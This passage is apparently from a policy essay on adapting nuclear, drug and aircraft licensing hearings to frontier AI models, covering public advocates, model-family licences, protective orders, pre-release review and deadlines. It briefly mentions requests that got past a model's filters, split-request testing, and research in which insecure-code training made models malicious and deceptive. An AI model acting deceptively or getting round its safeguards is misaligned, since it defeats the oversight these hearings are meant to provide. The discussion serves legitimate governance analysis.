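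The seven-week figure also measures how long a model stayed in first place, not how long people used it. A developer can keep selling a model after a rival overtakes it, and a model that can write attack code remains just as dangerous. The figure does show that a regulator couldn't give every model the kind of hearing a new reactor gets, because the developer would probably have applied to release its next model before a year-long hearing on the current one ended.

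### Possible remedies

The older hearings fit AI badly in several ways, but a licensing law could adapt them. Some possible changes appear in published proposals for AI. Others are inferences from how regulators handle reactors, drugs and electricity prices.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Published proposal or inference |
|---|---|---|
| A funded public advocate | Harm without a neighbourhood | Inference from California's utility cases |
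| Licences for families of models | Frequent changes | Published: Mark and Scher cite work that applies aircraft certification to AI. Adding a hearing is an inference |
| Hearings on safety standards | Frequent changes | Inference from the NRC's use of general rules |
| Cleared outside experts | Trade secrets and dangerous technical detail | Inference from NRC protective orders |
| Approval before training | Internal use before release | Published: Mark and Scher analyse it, and Carpenter and Ezell raise it as a question |
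| Conditional release | Delay, including delay by rivals | Licences that lapse are a published idea of Mark and Scher's; limited release during a hearing is an inference |
| Fixed deadlines | Delay, including delay by rivals | Published: Mark and Scher call for prompt decisions, and the FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for emergency orders |

### Harm without a neighbourhood

A criminal could use the hypothetical model to attack a hospital a thousand miles from the developer. Like a reactor's neighbours, and unlike people who take a drug, the hospital's patients never agreed to the risk. The AI Now Institute makes a related point about ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and insurance, where companies often use a system on people who didn't choose it and may not know about it. But distance can't determine who may take part in a hearing about a model, as it can with the NRC's fifty-mile circle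 around a reactor. Requiring a special injury would exclude almost everyone, while accepting any injury would admit millions of people.

A public advocate would avoid this choice. Congress could create an office with its own engineers to contest weak applications, and the security group could take its evidence there without proving standing. California already has a state advocate for electricity customers. But an advocate might ignore a good objection, especially if the president could dismiss an advocate who annoyed a favoured company. Congress could guard against this by also letting a limited number of qualified research groups file contentions themselves.

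Developers' fees could pay for the advocate, but that could give developers some leverage over it. According to the AI Now Institute, drug companies have some leverage over the FDA because it has to report regularly on its budget to the companies that pay its fees. Congress could reduce that problem by setting the advocate's fee in the statute instead of letting the advocate negotiate it with the industry.

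None of this would guarantee access to the federal courts, where a group would still have to meet the constitutional test for standing.

### Models that keep changing

The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft design once and then certifies the manufacturer to build copies. The NRC's certified reactor designs work similarly. A regulator could approve a family of models and specify which updates the developer may make without further approval. In the hypothetical case, the licence might cover minor improvements but require a new application if the developer weakened the filters or let the model act on the internet unsupervised.

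It is hard to tell which updates are minor. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A list of permitted changes would therefore be unreliable by itself. The developer could also rerun a standard set of tests after every update and face a new hearing only if the results got worse, but this would miss dangers the tests didn't cover.

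General standards would save even more time, because the regulator could decide once for every developer, for example, whether testers must try split requests. But writing those standards can also be slow. Mark and Scher calculate that White House officials may take up to 90 days to review a major proposal and another 90 to review the final version, with a public comment period of at least 30 to 60 days in between. If the regulator wants to collect information from developers, it may need a separate approval that can take 208 days. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI licensing from White House review and from the duty to invite public comments.

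That would produce standards faster, but outsiders would lose their chance to comment on them. If the law also copied the NRC's ban on challenging a regulation in an individual case, the security group might have nowhere to argue that the standard should include split requests. A law that removed the comment period should let people challenge the standard when the regulator applies it.

### Secrets in the evidence

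Some of the evidence would be useful to rivals, such as how the developer trained its model, or to criminals, such as the exact requests that got past its filters. Under a protective order like those the NRC uses, two members of the university group could use the full test report in their arguments, while the public would see a redacted version.

Intervenors would need access to sensitive information before filing their contentions, as a board allowed for some of it in the Palisades steam generator case. Cleared researchers might be unable to publish what they learned, and a university laboratory with many foreign students might have few people who qualified. Carpenter and Ezell warn that internal testing may not be well documented, and a protective order can't provide access to records that don't exist. The law would have to require developers to keep records of their tests.

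### Use inside the company

Helen Toner, the interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. In an article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, she says that barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the time during which nobody outside the company could examine the model. If she is right, a slow release hearing could make the public less safe even if it improved the tests.

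A decision before training could deal with part of this. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a developer should need approval for a large training run, and Mark and Scher suggest applying certification standards from the time a developer starts planning a model. There would be no test results to examine at that stage, but a hearing could consider whether the developer could stop a thief from copying the weights and whether anyone would monitor how employees used the model. The developer's plans for both are so sensitive that experts with security clearances might have to review them on paper, without a public hearing.

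### Rivals, deadlines and conditional release

A company with a competing model could fund an objection just to delay the launch. Londoño reports that the claims about ways to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable came from another private entity. A self-interested claim can still be true, and rival developers know better than almost anyone where to look for faults, so excluding them completely would waste that knowledge.

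Brand-name drug companies have filed petitions with the FDA that could hold up cheaper generic versions. In 2007 Congress amended section 505 so that the FDA may delay a generic drug because of a petition only if the delay is necessary to protect public health. The petitioner must disclose who paid for the petition, and the FDA now has 150 days to answer it. A similar rule for AI could let a rival submit evidence but not become a party.

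Conditional release would reduce the incentive to delay the hearing. During the hearing, the developer could offer the model to a limited group of approved customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This would earn the developer some money and give the board evidence from real use. It works only if the developer can withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the hearing would have to come before the release.

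Companies may also neglect the conditions once they are selling a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Mark and Scher suggest licences that lapse unless the developer renews them. But the expiry date would have little effect unless Congress exempted AI licences from the rule that let Indian Point's reactors keep running during their renewal case.

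The law would also need to say what happens if the hearing misses its deadline. It could let the limited release continue until the board rules, and pause the countdown whenever the developer is slow to hand over its records. Automatic approval would give the developer a reason to withhold documents, while automatic refusal would give a rival a reason to add objections.

Many disputes about models might not need months of testimony, because a few researchers can try thousands of requests on a model in a week, while a drug company may need years to run another trial. The board in the hypothetical case could order the developer to give the security group supervised access for two weeks, then check whether the filters had held.
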